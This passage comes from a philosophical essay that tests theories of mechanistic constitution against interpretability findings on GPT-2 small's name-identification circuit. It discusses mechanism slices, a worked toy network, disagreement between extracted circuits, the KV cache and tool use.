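Krickel considers the objection that a component active at the very start has no earlier part of the phenomenon to cause it, and one active at the very end has no later part to affect. She replies by dividing the first or last stage more finely. This isn't needed if the naming begins when the prompt arrives, because the model looks up the tokens' starting vectors before layer 0 runs and computes the logits after layer 11. It would be needed if the phenomenon began at layer 7, since heads 7.3 and 7.9 would then have no earlier stage. Each head's activity could be divided into two steps, computing attention weights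 and then moving information. Even then, only the second step would have a cause inside the phenomenon.

The third condition can also admit too many components. Every head that writes anything changes the residual stream, so if a "stage" of the model's processing is the full list of numbers, every such head changes the next stage. The mouse's stomach likewise affects later states of its body, and Krickel can exclude it only because the later stages are stages of *navigating*. For GPT-2, they have to be stages of naming someone, for instance how strongly the model attends to "Mary" rather than "John". A head that only keeps track of punctuation then fails the condition.

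### From the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers

A head weights each available position by comparing a *query* from the position where it writes with a *key* from that position. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the S-Inhibition heads add a signal to the stream at the final "to" that mostly concerns whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The Name Movers use this signal in their queries, which shifts their attention from "John" towards "Mary".

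Wang and colleagues found this connection by replacing the outputs of earlier heads only along the path into the Name Movers' queries. Replacing the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads this way lowered the logit difference significantly. So head 8.6 causes part of what head 9.9 does, and both act inside the process from prompt to logits, which is the structure Krickel's definition describes.

Kadu and colleagues studied the same pairs of heads. They asked whether a Name Mover's measured effect on the answer stays the same after an S-Inhibition head changes. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the researchers force the S-Inhibition head's output to $u$ and the Name Mover's to $v$, with 0 standing for each head's usual output. They calculated

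$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

which is zero if the Name Mover's effect is the same in both cases. To take invented numbers, suppose the logit difference is normally 3.50 and falls to 3.00 when they replace only the Name Mover's output, an effect of −0.50. Replacing only the S-Inhibition head's output, with the Name Mover's held at its usual value, gives 3.20. Replacing both gives 2.71. The Name Mover's effect is now −0.49, so T is 0.01, or 2 per cent of the original effect.

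Kadu and colleagues paired each of four S-Inhibition heads with each of three Name Movers and tested the 12 pairs on three prompts. Of the 36 runs, 31 were usable, and each run tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the typical size of T (its root mean square) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's typical effect. T was larger for some combinations, and the median of the runs' largest values was 17.4 per cent.

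They had chosen this analysis after seeing the data, so they registered a replication on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. In all eight templates, the median size of T was below 0.10 logits and below 1 per cent of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. In the original runs, this range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1 per cent of the range was about 6.5 per cent of the typical effect. They also planned a comparison with four heads from layers 0 to 3 that have no known role in the task, but it was inconclusive because most values of T for these heads were too small to distinguish clearly from rounding error. Since the plan required every criterion to pass, they still call the result exploratory.

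Forcing the Name Mover's output cuts the path through which the S-Inhibition head normally changes it. Kadu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' account. They found that, after both heads have written, the model combines the two outputs almost additively. This fits the idea that each head makes its own contribution to the answer, but it doesn't show that either head is a constituent, since the effects of two outside causes can also add up.

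An effect can change a great deal when researchers let the downstream head respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that without head 8.6, the two Negative Name Movers reduced support for the right answer by only half as much. The effect of head 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62 logits, and that of head 11.10 fell from 0.83 to 0.41.

### Testing one mechanism slice at a time

Harbecke's regularity theory calls for a different kind of test because it requires minimally sufficient conditions. To find such conditions, a researcher would ideally observe every combination of the factors. Harbecke (2018) points out in *Constitutive inference and the problem of a complete variation of factors* that this is often impossible for constituents.

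Causation among a mechanism's parts makes them hard to class. In *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, Harbecke describes a mechanism with seven factors, F1 to F7, in which F2 helps to cause F4 and F4 helps to cause F7, so F7 normally never occurs without F2. An experimenter could inhibit F2 and "repair" the chain by producing F7 directly. But the behaviour then stays the same, so F2 looks irrelevant even though it is assumed to be a constituent.

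Harbecke's solution is to test only sets that satisfy *independent instantiability*, meaning that no factor in the set is a direct or indirect causal effect of another. A set of this kind drawn from a single mechanism is called a mechanism slice. The experimenter tests each maximal slice, one to which no other factor can be added, and counts a factor as a constituent if it is non-redundant in at least one of them. The seven-factor example has five maximal slices, including {F1, F2, F3} and {F5, F7}, and testing them identifies all seven factors as constituents. The interventions must act on the factors directly. For example, F3 causes both F5 and F6, so an experimenter who could change F5 and F6 only by changing F3 would never see them vary separately.

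The heads in one layer of a transformer meet this requirement because they can't affect one another within the same pass. The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit fall into 11 slices, one for each layer that contains any of them. Testing every on/off combination of all 26 heads would take about 67 million runs per prompt, while testing them slice by slice takes 116.

The slices don't match Wang and colleagues' classes of heads. The four S-Inhibition heads don't form a slice, because 7.3 and 7.9 are upstream of 8.6 and 8.10, and the three Name Movers don't form one either. A slice can also span layers. Head 11.2 at "Mary" and head 9.9 at "to" can't affect each other, so a researcher could test them together. A layer's MLP can share a slice with the layer's heads in Pythia models, where the MLP and heads run in parallel, but not in GPT-2.

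The method assumes that the cases being compared are alike in every relevant respect except the factors under test. Harbecke concedes that nobody can be certain of this in a real experiment on people or animals. This similarity is much easier to ensure in a forward pass, where the prompt and weights can be kept identical and an ablation changes nothing upstream.

But testing each slice separately can miss interactions between layers. Backup head 10.2 has an effect of only 0.05 logits in the intact model, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this rises to 0.31 once the Name Movers are removed. Two of the three Name Movers are in layer 9, so a test confined to the heads of layer 10 can't reproduce that comparison.

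### Whether causal tests are enough

Harbecke discusses the objection that ordinary methods for finding causes are enough, which would make his method unnecessary. According to this objection, if switching off a factor changes a phenomenon that takes time, the change comes slightly later than the switching off, so the factor has caused a change in a later stage of the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini make a related point about Craver and colleagues' newer account, on which constituents are whatever lies causally between a phenomenon's input and output. They argue that, on this account, searching for constituents is just searching for the causal structure between the input and output.

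Harbecke's first reply relies on proportionality, the idea that a cause should be about as detailed as its effect. For example, a driver stops because the light is red, and it would be odd to cite the exact shade. Harbecke argues that a phenomenon's constituents are often too fine-grained to count as causes of its output, and that its stages may be too fine-grained as well.

This is not convincing for attention heads. Head 9.9's output is 768 numbers, far more detail than we need to explain why "Mary" beat "John", but we can remove the mismatch in detail by describing the same output with a single number, the amount it adds to the lead of "Mary" over "John". Harbecke's own example has a similar problem. Constituents F5 and F7 jointly cause the behaviour that shows whether the phenomenon has occurred, so at least these two are not too fine-grained to cause it.

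Harbecke's other reply is that researchers in cognitive science often can't identify the stages. His example is the tendency to conform to a group. Researchers observe only the behaviour that results from this tendency. He sees an obstacle in principle to dividing it into stages inside someone's head, so researchers can detect only a change in the whole tendency.

In a forward pass, a researcher can read every activation at every layer and position. The reply therefore fails as Harbecke states it, but a weaker version holds, because a list of 768 numbers doesn't by itself describe a stage of naming someone. Converting the residual stream after each layer into provisional logits and tracking the lead of "Mary" over "John" isn't enough, because a head that only redirects the Name Movers may leave this lead unchanged when it writes. Such a head would seem to have done nothing at step 8, even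 if it had just supplied the information that later heads need to avoid "John". A useful description of the stages has to include this information. Finding such a description takes work, but Wang and colleagues have already done much of it for this circuit, so there is no obstacle in principle.

We can concede the objection and keep the inclusion condition. Causal tests show which events affect later stages, but we still need a boundary to class a name in the prompt as an outside cause and head 8.6 as a part. Harbecke accepts something close to this when he says that researchers who knew all the causal connections could infer that every element that affects the output and occurs in the phenomenon's region is a constituent.

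### A toy pass with every case

An invented network shows how much the classing of layers depends on the choice of test. Its input p is 0 or 1. Layer 1 has two heads, A and D, which each output p. Layer 2 has one head, B, which copies A's output. Nothing uses D's output. The answer is positive if A + 3B − 2 is greater than 0.

When the input is 1, every head outputs 1 and the score is 2. When the input is 0, every head outputs 0 and the score is −2. The three heads therefore have identical outputs in ordinary runs, and we can tell them apart only by intervening.

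A and D are in the same layer and form a slice. If we set them separately and let B copy A as usual, we get:

| A | D | B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | negative |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | negative |

The answer depends on A, and D is redundant. In layer 2 we test B alone. With input 1, switching B off lowers the score from 2 to −1. With input 0, switching it on raises the score from −2 to 1. The slices therefore give A and B as constituents and leave out D, which seems right.

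Now suppose we ignore the rule and set A and B independently:

| A | B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | negative |

The answer follows B in all four cases. Switching A changes the score by 1 but never its sign, so A is not part of the minimally sufficient condition.

Testing B alone had already produced these four combinations, two with each input, so the experimenter has seen that A makes no difference once B is fixed. The slice rule prevents this from counting against A. In any chain where each link fully determines the next, fixing the last link makes all the earlier ones redundant, so without some such rule, only the last step before the answer could be a constituent.

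Whether A drops out also depends on the threshold. If the rule were A + 3B − 3.5, the answer would be positive only when both heads were on, and A would count even when we set the heads independently. A would also count under the original rule if the phenomenon were a score of exactly 2 rather than any positive score. Researchers who measure logit differences will often see a direct effect that is lost in an on/off description.

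The interaction between the heads resembles the one that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured. With input 1, removing A and letting B respond lowers the score by 4. Removing B alone lowers it by 3. Removing both lowers it by 4, which is 3 less than the sum of the separate losses.

Whether the phenomenon occurred with A off and B on depends on what we take the phenomenon to be. If it is a positive answer, it occurred. If it is the usual process from input to answer, we can look inside and see that A was off and that the experimenter supplied B's output. Harbecke says that slices would be unnecessary if researchers could observe the phenomenon directly, and this case suggests why, since they might then notice that something was missing. But A's activity is missing from the phenomenon only if it belongs there, which the test was meant to establish.

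### Minimal sets that leave layers uncovered

The toy pass also shows a difficulty in Harbecke's definition. The argument below is based on the definition, not on an experiment, and does not appear in the works discussed here.

Suppose a phenomenon extends over several layers, and the answer is the sign that it has occurred. Because the weights are fixed, the complete residual stream after any one layer determines everything that follows, including the answer. Some set of factors from that layer is therefore sufficient for the answer, and removing the redundant ones makes it minimally sufficient. If we add an activity from another layer, the set is no longer minimal, because it was already sufficient. Without it, the set occupies only one of the phenomenon's several layers, so the covering clause fails.

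In the toy pass, where the phenomenon takes up both layers, the options are:

| Set | Minimally sufficient? | Covers both layers? |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no |
| B | yes | no |
| A and B | no | yes |

No set meets both requirements, so taken literally, the definition makes neither head a constituent. Harbecke recognizes that the seven factors in his example don't together form a minimally sufficient condition. But his covering clause requires the phenomenon to lie within the combined region of a *single* minimally sufficient set. The set {F5, F7} occurs at the end of the mechanism, so it can't cover the time when F1 and F2 occur.

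The difficulty affects chains, but not every process that spans several layers. Suppose two heads in different layers read different words of the prompt, neither reads the other's output, and a positive answer requires both. Then one minimally sufficient set contains both heads and so covers both layers. Transformers allow this because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is already there. But the connection from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers is a chain, so the difficulty applies to it.

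One possible reply is to include the fixed weights of later layers in the sufficient condition. A guarantees a positive answer only if the layer-2 weights make B copy A. If we count networks with other weights among the possible cases, A and the layer-2 weights are together minimally sufficient, and they cover both layers.

This works for A but not for B. Once B is on, the layer-1 weights no longer matter, so adding them to B's set would make it redundant, but without them the set doesn't cover layer 1. We would have to accept that A is a constituent and B isn't, although B has the larger direct effect on the score. One could also argue that A's output stays in the stream and so reaches layer 2, while B's output doesn't reach back into layer 1.

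The reply has two further problems. It counts weights as constituents, although researchers usually treat these standing conditions as background. It also makes the covering clause much less useful as a check for missing parts. Every layer has weights, so the weights of layer 2 would satisfy the clause for that layer even if a researcher had overlooked B.

A better repair is to apply the minimal sufficiency requirement to each slice separately and the covering requirement to all the slices together. In the toy pass, A comes from the layer-1 slice and B from the layer-2 slice, and together they cover both layers. D is still excluded because it is redundant in every slice. Harbecke likewise tests slices separately and then combines the results in one list.

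The repair weakens his argument that a phenomenon can be identical with its mechanism. That argument needs a single minimally sufficient set that always occupies the phenomenon's exact region. After the repair, a combination of slices fills the region, and in a chain that combination isn't minimally sufficient. Identifying the naming of "Mary" with the activity of the whole circuit therefore needs a separate argument.

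## Checking what inclusion wrongly lets in

A car's mud-flaps and windscreen wipers are parts of the car, but unlike the engine and fuel tank, they don't help it accelerate. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* uses this example to distinguish the parts of a system from the components of a mechanism. The inclusion condition alone can't draw that distinction, because the mud-flaps remain part of the car the whole time it accelerates. A forward pass has the same problem on a much larger scale.

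### How little inclusion excludes

Suppose the phenomenon is the whole process by which GPT-2 small computes its logits from the sentence about Mary and John. All 144 attention heads are then inside it. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published includes only 26 of them, so the other 118 satisfy the inclusion condition without being in the circuit. The gap is wider if we count each head separately at each position, since only 26 of the 2,160 head outputs belong to the circuit.

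The pass also contains 180 MLP outputs and 375 normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before it enters a component. (Each position has 25 of these steps, two per layer and one before the logits.) The model also adds biases, which are learned constants that don't depend on the input. All of these are inside the phenomenon too.

The order of computation rules out only 168 candidates, the outputs of the 12 last-layer heads at the 14 earlier positions. These outputs can't reach the final "to" because no later layer remains to carry them there. The requirement of a minimally sufficient condition has to exclude 1,966 of the remaining 1,992.

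The inclusion requirement still rules out the training run and the user's typing as constituents, but within the forward pass only non-redundancy separates constituents from everything else. Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, call non-redundancy the essential ingredient of a regularity theory of causation, because a pattern of dependence tracks causation only if it has no redundant elements. A regularity theory of constitution relies on non-redundancy just as heavily here.

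### A parallel chain and a dead end

Harbecke considers two cases in which something irrelevant happens in the same region as the phenomenon. In one, two causal chains run side by side. F1 and F2 together cause F4, which causes F7, and this chain produces the behaviour by which researchers detect the phenomenon. In the other chain, F3 causes F6, and neither affects that behaviour.

Harbecke's difference tests, in which the experimenter varies only factors that don't cause one another, are meant to exclude F3 and F6. With F1, F2 and F3, she finds that the behaviour needs F1 and F2 but is the same whether F3 is on or off. With F6 and F7, only F7 matters. F3 and F6 turn out to be redundant in every set that contains them, so the method leaves both out. (Harbecke lists five maximal sets. F4 and F6 form a sixth under his rule, but testing it gives the same verdict.)

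Transformers have parallel chains because they predict a next token at every position, not only the last. Suppose that at "store", a head in layer 4 records that the sentence began with "When", and a head in layer 8 uses this to raise the logit of a comma. Both heads act inside the pass. If an experimenter removes one or both, the prediction after "store" changes, but "Mary" keeps the same lead over "John" at the end of the sentence. She needs the experiment to know this, because the layer-8 head could have affected the final "to" through layers 9 to 11.

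The dead-end case is harder, because the irrelevant factor is an effect of a real constituent. F3 now belongs to the mechanism and causes both F5 and F6. F6 helps to cause F7, and so the behaviour, but F5 leads nowhere. In ordinary runs F5 is on exactly when F3 is on, so it accompanies the phenomenon as regularly as F3 does. The difference tests give:

| Factors tested together | Needed for the behaviour | Redundant |
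|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | F1, F2, F3 | none |
| F1, F2, F5, F6 | F1, F2, F6 | F5 |
| F3, F4 | F3, F4 | none |
| F4, F5, F6 | F4, F6 | F5 |
| F5, F7 | F7 | F5 |

As before, this works only if the experimenter can switch F5 directly and not just by way of F3.

In the transformer example, head 0.1 signals at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Suppose a last-layer head reads this signal at the same position and uses it to predict the next word, "gave". Its output differs between prompts with and without a repeated name, so a researcher who only recorded activations might take it for part of the naming. But if she removes the head's output at that position, or patches in its output from another prompt, the logits at the final position do not change at all. A dead end in an early layer is harder to spot because later heads could have read it, as B could have read the unused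 head D in the toy pass.

Exact zeros are rare outside the last layer, partly because of normalisation. Suppose the final residual stream is (2, 0, −1, −1), where the first number becomes the logit of "Mary" and the second the logit of "John". Normalisation subtracts the mean (0) and divides by the standard deviation (1.22), so "Mary" leads by 1.63. Now suppose a head adds (0, 0, 3, −3). This changes neither name's number, but it doubles the standard deviation to 2.45, so the lead falls to 0.82. An experimenter who removes this head will see the lead double.

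Harbecke discusses a related objection, that an intervention on a part may change the phenomenon by some other route. He replies that if the phenomenon changes when a dead end such as F5 is switched, a real constituent must have changed too. The compared cases then differ in more than the factor under test, so the experimenter shouldn't draw any conclusion. This reply doesn't cover normalisation, because the head itself changed the scale and the experimenter's controls were fine. She can hold the scale at its usual value and repeat the test to see whether the head matters in any other way. Whether the head is redundant also depends on which phenomenon she means. In the example, "Mary" leads with or without the head, so the head is redundant for naming the right person but not for the size of the lead.

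She can also disturb the excluded parts together. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hold that an interpretation of a model should remain valid after any change to components outside the circuit, and they use such changes to generate variants of a model that should share one interpretation. If the variants stopped naming the right person, the list of parts would be incomplete.

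### The bicycle's bottom bracket

Difference tests can also let in too much, because a phenomenon may depend on things that hardly seem to be parts of it. Craver and colleagues use the bicycle's bottom bracket to raise this problem. Someone could drive the bicycle by turning the spindle that the bracket holds, but not by doing anything to the bracket itself. The bracket doesn't respond to pedalling either, so it fails their matched-experiments criterion, which requires, among other things, that a part respond to the input.

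They still count the bracket as a constituent. Without it, pedalling would not move the rider, and it is part of an event that takes place between the pedalling and the moving. They think every mechanism has parts like this. For instance, a roundworm backs away when touched, and the nerve cell that detects the touch exists whether or not anyone touches the worm.

Baumgartner and Casini reply that the bracket is between pedalling and moving in time, and perhaps in space, but not causally, because pedalling has no effect on it. They compare it to the oxygen in a forest fire, which a burning match needs to start the fire but doesn't produce. If Craver and colleagues widened their account to admit any standing condition of the process, every phenomenon would have countless constituents, including gravity, nuclear forces and moderate temperatures. Requiring the condition to affect events between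 the input and the output wouldn't help, since wind and road friction do that too.

Craver's 2007 part-whole clause would count the bracket as a constituent and exclude gravity. But Craver and colleagues have dropped that clause, and they no longer require a phenomenon to involve a single acting object. They add that requiring a constituent to be part of "the system" is uninformative if "the system" just means whatever is involved in the process. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that Craver and colleagues must either accept gravity as a constituent or require an acting object again.

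This requirement is easy to restore for a language model, because the model is clearly the object that performs the forward pass. It excludes the data centre's electricity supply and the room's temperature, although the pass depends on both.

### Weights, biases and position vectors

Every weight also meets this requirement. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, counting biases and the vectors that encode token positions. Like the bracket, they are parts of the whole that acts, they don't change with the input, and changing enough of them would end the behaviour.

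The weights also exist before and after the forward pass. But as with the mouse's hippocampus, only the activity has to fit inside the phenomenon, and the use of a weight during the pass does fit. If a weight's region covered its whole existence, that region would contain the phenomenon instead of lying inside it, and the weight couldn't be a constituent.

Being part of the model and present throughout the pass is not enough to make something a constituent of it. GPT-2 has learned a vector for each of 1,024 positions, and a 15-token prompt uses only 15 of them. The other 1,009 are also present throughout, but changing them leaves the logits exactly as they were, so a difference test excludes them. The weights that the model does use are harder to classify.

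One argument for counting the weights is that they determine what each component does. With other weights, head 9.9 might attend to "drink" instead of "Mary" on the same prompt. Position vectors seem even harder to leave out, because a Previous Token Head needs some positional information to find the preceding word. Researchers can also test weights by removing them, as they do heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to search for circuits, and mentions that one of them, DiscoGP, can remove weights as well as connections between components.

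The weights are the same on every prompt, so non-redundancy excludes them as long as we compare only runs of one trained model.

In the toy pass, whether the bias is redundant depends on which cases we consider. The answer is positive if A + 3B − 2 is greater than 0, where −2 is the bias. In ordinary runs, A and B are either both on or both off, so the scores are 2 and −2. Without the bias, they would be 4 and 0. Since 0 is not greater than 0, both answers would stay the same, so the bias is redundant in these cases. But if an experimenter switches B off while A is on, the score is −1 with the bias and 1 without it, so the bias decides the answer.

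One possible defence of the bracket is that standing conditions belong to the substrate of a process. Baumgartner and Casini object that a substrate is not one of the causes or effects in the process it supports. This seems to describe weights accurately, so it has little force as an objection in their case. In a causal diagram of a forward pass, the activations are the variables, and the weights determine how each variable depends on the others.

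It therefore seems best to list weights and biases as background, not as constituents, for a particular run. They belong among the constituents if the phenomenon is the model's standing capacity, or if the question is why two models behave differently. Position vectors are also fixed, but the prompt determines which token each one is added to. If someone adds a word at the start of the sentence, the second "John" moves from position 10 to position 11 and gets a different vector. Because this addition step depends on the input, it can be a constituent even though the stored vector is background.

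Chen and colleagues draw a similar line. They leave biases and normalisation out of their graph of the model and test every circuit with the weights unchanged. *Parts and resources* argues that mechanists must make this kind of choice, since they have to delimit the potential causes before they can pick out the real components.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Several studies from 2026 found that researchers who test the same behaviour often find quite different parts. They should find roughly the same ones, given how much depends on non-redundancy.

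Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that still produce the right person's name when every other connection is set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every test prompt right. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 connections and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Only 11 connections were in all 20 circuits, while 7,382, about 23 per cent of all the connections in the model, were in at least one. So the number of constituents could be 11 or 7,382, depending on whether a constituent has to belong to every circuit or to at least one.

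Harbecke's definition allows for alternative sets, but those he gives for potentiation occur in different parts of the hippocampus. In Mackie's house fire, the experts could check that nobody had knocked over a stove. The connections in all 20 circuits are present in the same model on the same prompt, so we cannot rule out alternatives by their absence to find which circuit constituted the naming on this occasion.

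These circuits are also probably not minimally sufficient. The 11 shared connections alone reach over 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, reach 86.7 per cent. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Testing one connection at a time would therefore class all three as redundant. Each can still meet Mackie's condition, because any two are enough with the rest of the model in place.

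Head 10.7 is unexpected on this path because it normally lowers the logit of the name it attends to. A possible explanation is that, with nearly everything else set to zero, the head attends equally to every token and so lowers "John" twice and "Mary" only once. If so, the three connections are sufficient for the right answer but don't produce it the way the intact model does.

The choice of parts also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. In the median case, 88.6 per cent of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. When they did the same with individual neurons inside the MLPs, the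 figure was 3.9 per cent.

The heads and MLPs were consistent partly because they weren't specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. These components respond to the input, so they aren't standing conditions in the way that weights are, but they resemble the bracket in being needed for almost anything the model does. The circuits found also depended on the search method. The circuits two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

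Makou and colleagues kept the task and the search method fixed and changed only the prompts. Pythia models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, with tokens drawn from either common or rare parts of the vocabulary. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three circuits extracted from tokens of similar frequency. Yet across the five models, circuits performed almost exactly as well on the prompts used to extract another circuit with similar token frequency as on their own. They conclude that the search picks from a range of interchangeable circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) likewise warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially.

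Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that the circuits are interchangeable. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the naming circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. About 48 per cent of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44 per cent to late ones. Part of this disagreement came from differences in size, but even among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs pointed to different parts of the network.

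The two results are compatible because Mahale changed what the search measured and how it removed connections, while Makou and colleagues changed only the tokens. Circuits may well be interchangeable if they satisfy the same test on different prompts, but not necessarily if they satisfy different tests. So "head 9.9 is non-redundant" is incomplete unless the researcher also specifies the prompts, the measure of success, the kind of ablation and the size of the parts.

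She should also repeat the search and report how often each part appears. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses this frequency to sort connections into core, contingent and noise. Requiring a connection to appear every time is probably too strict. In the study by Makou and colleagues, the connections common to all five token conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding those that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. But even a connection that appears every time may be dispensable on its own, as each of the three connections through head 10.7 was.

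## Checking what inclusion wrongly leaves out

The inclusion condition can also exclude things that seem to belong to a phenomenon. A language model usually writes an answer over many forward passes, and each pass relies on what earlier passes computed. The answer may also depend on the model's notes, a document that software looked up, or a calculator. If the phenomenon is a single pass, none of these can be a constituent, however regularly the answer depends on them.

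### What the cache stores

Besides the queries and keys that it compares, an attention head computes a *value* at each position, which is the information it can move from there. If $\bar{x}$ is the rescaled residual stream at a position as it enters a layer, each head in the layer computes

$$k = \bar{x}\,W_K \quad \text{and} \quad v = \bar{x}\,W_V$$

where $k$ is the key, $v$ is the value, and the two matrices are among the model's fixed weights. (GPT-2 also adds a bias to each.)

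Because heads can't read later positions, a new token never changes the stream at an earlier one. The earlier keys and values stay the same, so software can store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The model adds to the cache whenever it processes a token and reads from it in every later pass. Queries don't go into the cache, because a position's query is useful only at that position.

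In GPT-2 small, the cache holds 18,432 numbers per token, 64 for the key and 64 for the value in each of 144 heads. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 kilobytes per token for a Gemma model with four billion parameters, or over 100 megabytes for a 20-turn conversation.

Mathematically, a model computes the same thing with the cache as without it. Qasim and colleagues ran six models both ways, always picking the highest-scoring token, and the first 30 tokens were identical every time. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) tested three other models on mathematical word problems. With 16-bit numbers, every pair of runs diverged within 128 tokens, but with 32-bit numbers, no token differed. The two papers' results are compatible because Qasim and colleagues' proof assumes that both runs perform their operations in the same order.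 Chodavarapu and Xu's runs did not, so rounding could change which of two nearly tied tokens scored higher, as in the Feynman experiment. This has more chances to happen in longer texts.

### One pass or fifteen

The sentence about Mary and John has 15 tokens, numbered from 0. At "went" (position 5), the Previous Token Heads record that the preceding word was "John", and this record becomes part of the layer-5 keys for "went". At the second "John" (position 10), induction head 5.5 uses one of these keys to find "went".

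If the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, it computes this key and uses it in the same layer of the same pass. If it processes the prompt token by token, it computes the key in the sixth pass, reads it from the cache in the eleventh and produces the answer in the fifteenth.

If the phenomenon is the pass that produces the answer, then the key and all the heads that act at earlier words are inside it in the first case and outside it in the second. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. In the second case, the 17 that act at the final "to" could still be constituents, but the other nine, including head 0.1, could be at most causes.

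This can't be right as an account of how the model produces "Mary". Apart from rounding, the two cases differ only in when the software ran each calculation. Every head receives the same input and produces the same output, and the dependencies are the same. If a researcher patches head 0.1's output at the second "John", the lead of "Mary" shrinks by the same amount in both cases, provided the patched result also reaches the cache.

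Here is how the layer-5 key for "went" fares under three descriptions of the phenomenon:

| The phenomenon is | Whole prompt in one pass | Token by token with a cache |
|---|---|---|
| the pass that produces the answer | inside | outside |
| what happens at the final "to" | outside | outside |
| the process from prompt to logits | inside | inside |

The verdict changes only when we define the phenomenon as a pass. A pass is a unit of scheduling, and an engineer can change how many passes a prompt takes without changing what the model computes. The other two descriptions cover the same layers and positions however the software schedules them. Both are legitimate, but an explanation of what happens at the final "to" can take the stored keys as input, while an explanation of how the model gets from the sentence to the name has to include where those keys came from.

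We also need to locate the parts by their position in the computation graph, not by clock time. Suppose the software processes the first clause of a prompt, stores its keys and values, and waits an hour for the user to type the rest. If we use clock time, the process from prompt to logits includes an hour when no head is active, so the covering clause fails. The graph has no such gap, because the stored key is a direct input to the head that reads it.

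The key can be a constituent even though Qasim and colleagues call the cache redundant, on the grounds that anyone who has the residual stream at a layer can recompute that layer's keys and values. In the cached run, the software has discarded the earlier stream, so the record at "went" can reach head 5.5 only through the key. Also, whenever one stage fully determines the next, the later stage looks redundant, and the slice rule exists to stop us from excluding it for that reason.

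The cache also matters for experiments. Chodavarapu and Xu tried to remove the difference between cached and uncached runs by patching the residual stream, but the median patch recovered less than 1 per cent of it. They conclude that the difference is in the stored keys and values. Similarly, a researcher who intervenes only in the last of 15 passes can't test the nine heads that acted in earlier passes, and might wrongly report that they make no difference.

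### When reuse changes the calculation

The argument for keeping the verdict the same holds only if the two runs perform the same calculation, and with some kinds of caching they don't. To save time, software may compute the keys and values for a passage on its own and later insert them into a longer prompt. *DARIC* (2026) describes such a system, in which the stored keys and values differ from those the model would have computed after the real preceding text. Recomputing the first tokens of each passage reduces the difference considerably.

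If the software had processed "John gave a drink" separately from "When Mary and John went to the store", head 0.1 would have had no earlier "John" to attend to at the second "John". If the software then joined the two stored passages and ran only the final "to" afresh, there would be no repeated-name signal at the second "John" for the S-Inhibition heads to read. We should expect a different list of constituents in this case, because head 0.1 would no longer do the same thing.

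Diffusion language models are another exception. They fill in the blanks of a text over several passes, not strictly from left to right. A newly filled blank can change the keys and values at earlier positions. According to *EntropyCache* (2026), the stored keys and values therefore drift from the correct ones until a full pass recomputes them.

### Written steps, retrieved text and tools

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant what 36 chairs cost. Software searches the price list and adds the line "chair: 47 euros" to the prompt. The model writes that 30 × 47 = 1,410 and 6 × 47 = 282. It sends both results to a calculator program, which returns 1,692. The model then answers "1,692 euros".

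If the phenomenon is only the writing of the final answer, the price, the written steps and the calculator are all outside it. If it runs from the customer's question to the answer, all three fall within that period. But the calculator is not part of the model, and the price list existed long before the question.

The written steps look like another case of the KV cache, since the model produces them in earlier passes and reads their keys and values later. But if we pasted the question and the written steps into a new prompt and ran everything in one pass, the activations would match those of the original run, apart from rounding, while the dependencies would not. Changing 36 chairs to 40 in the original run would lead the model to write 40 × 47, whereas the pasted steps are fixed text and would stay the same. The pasted version lacks the link from the model's logits through the software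 that picks each token and back into the model. So a researcher who studies written reasoning only by pasting in finished transcripts turns a possible constituent into an input.

Whether the written steps affect the answer is a separate question. If someone changes 282 to 292 before the model calls the calculator, and the model sends 292, the answer becomes 1,702, so it depended on the written step. If the model still sends 282, the step didn't affect the answer this time, even if the model always writes such steps.

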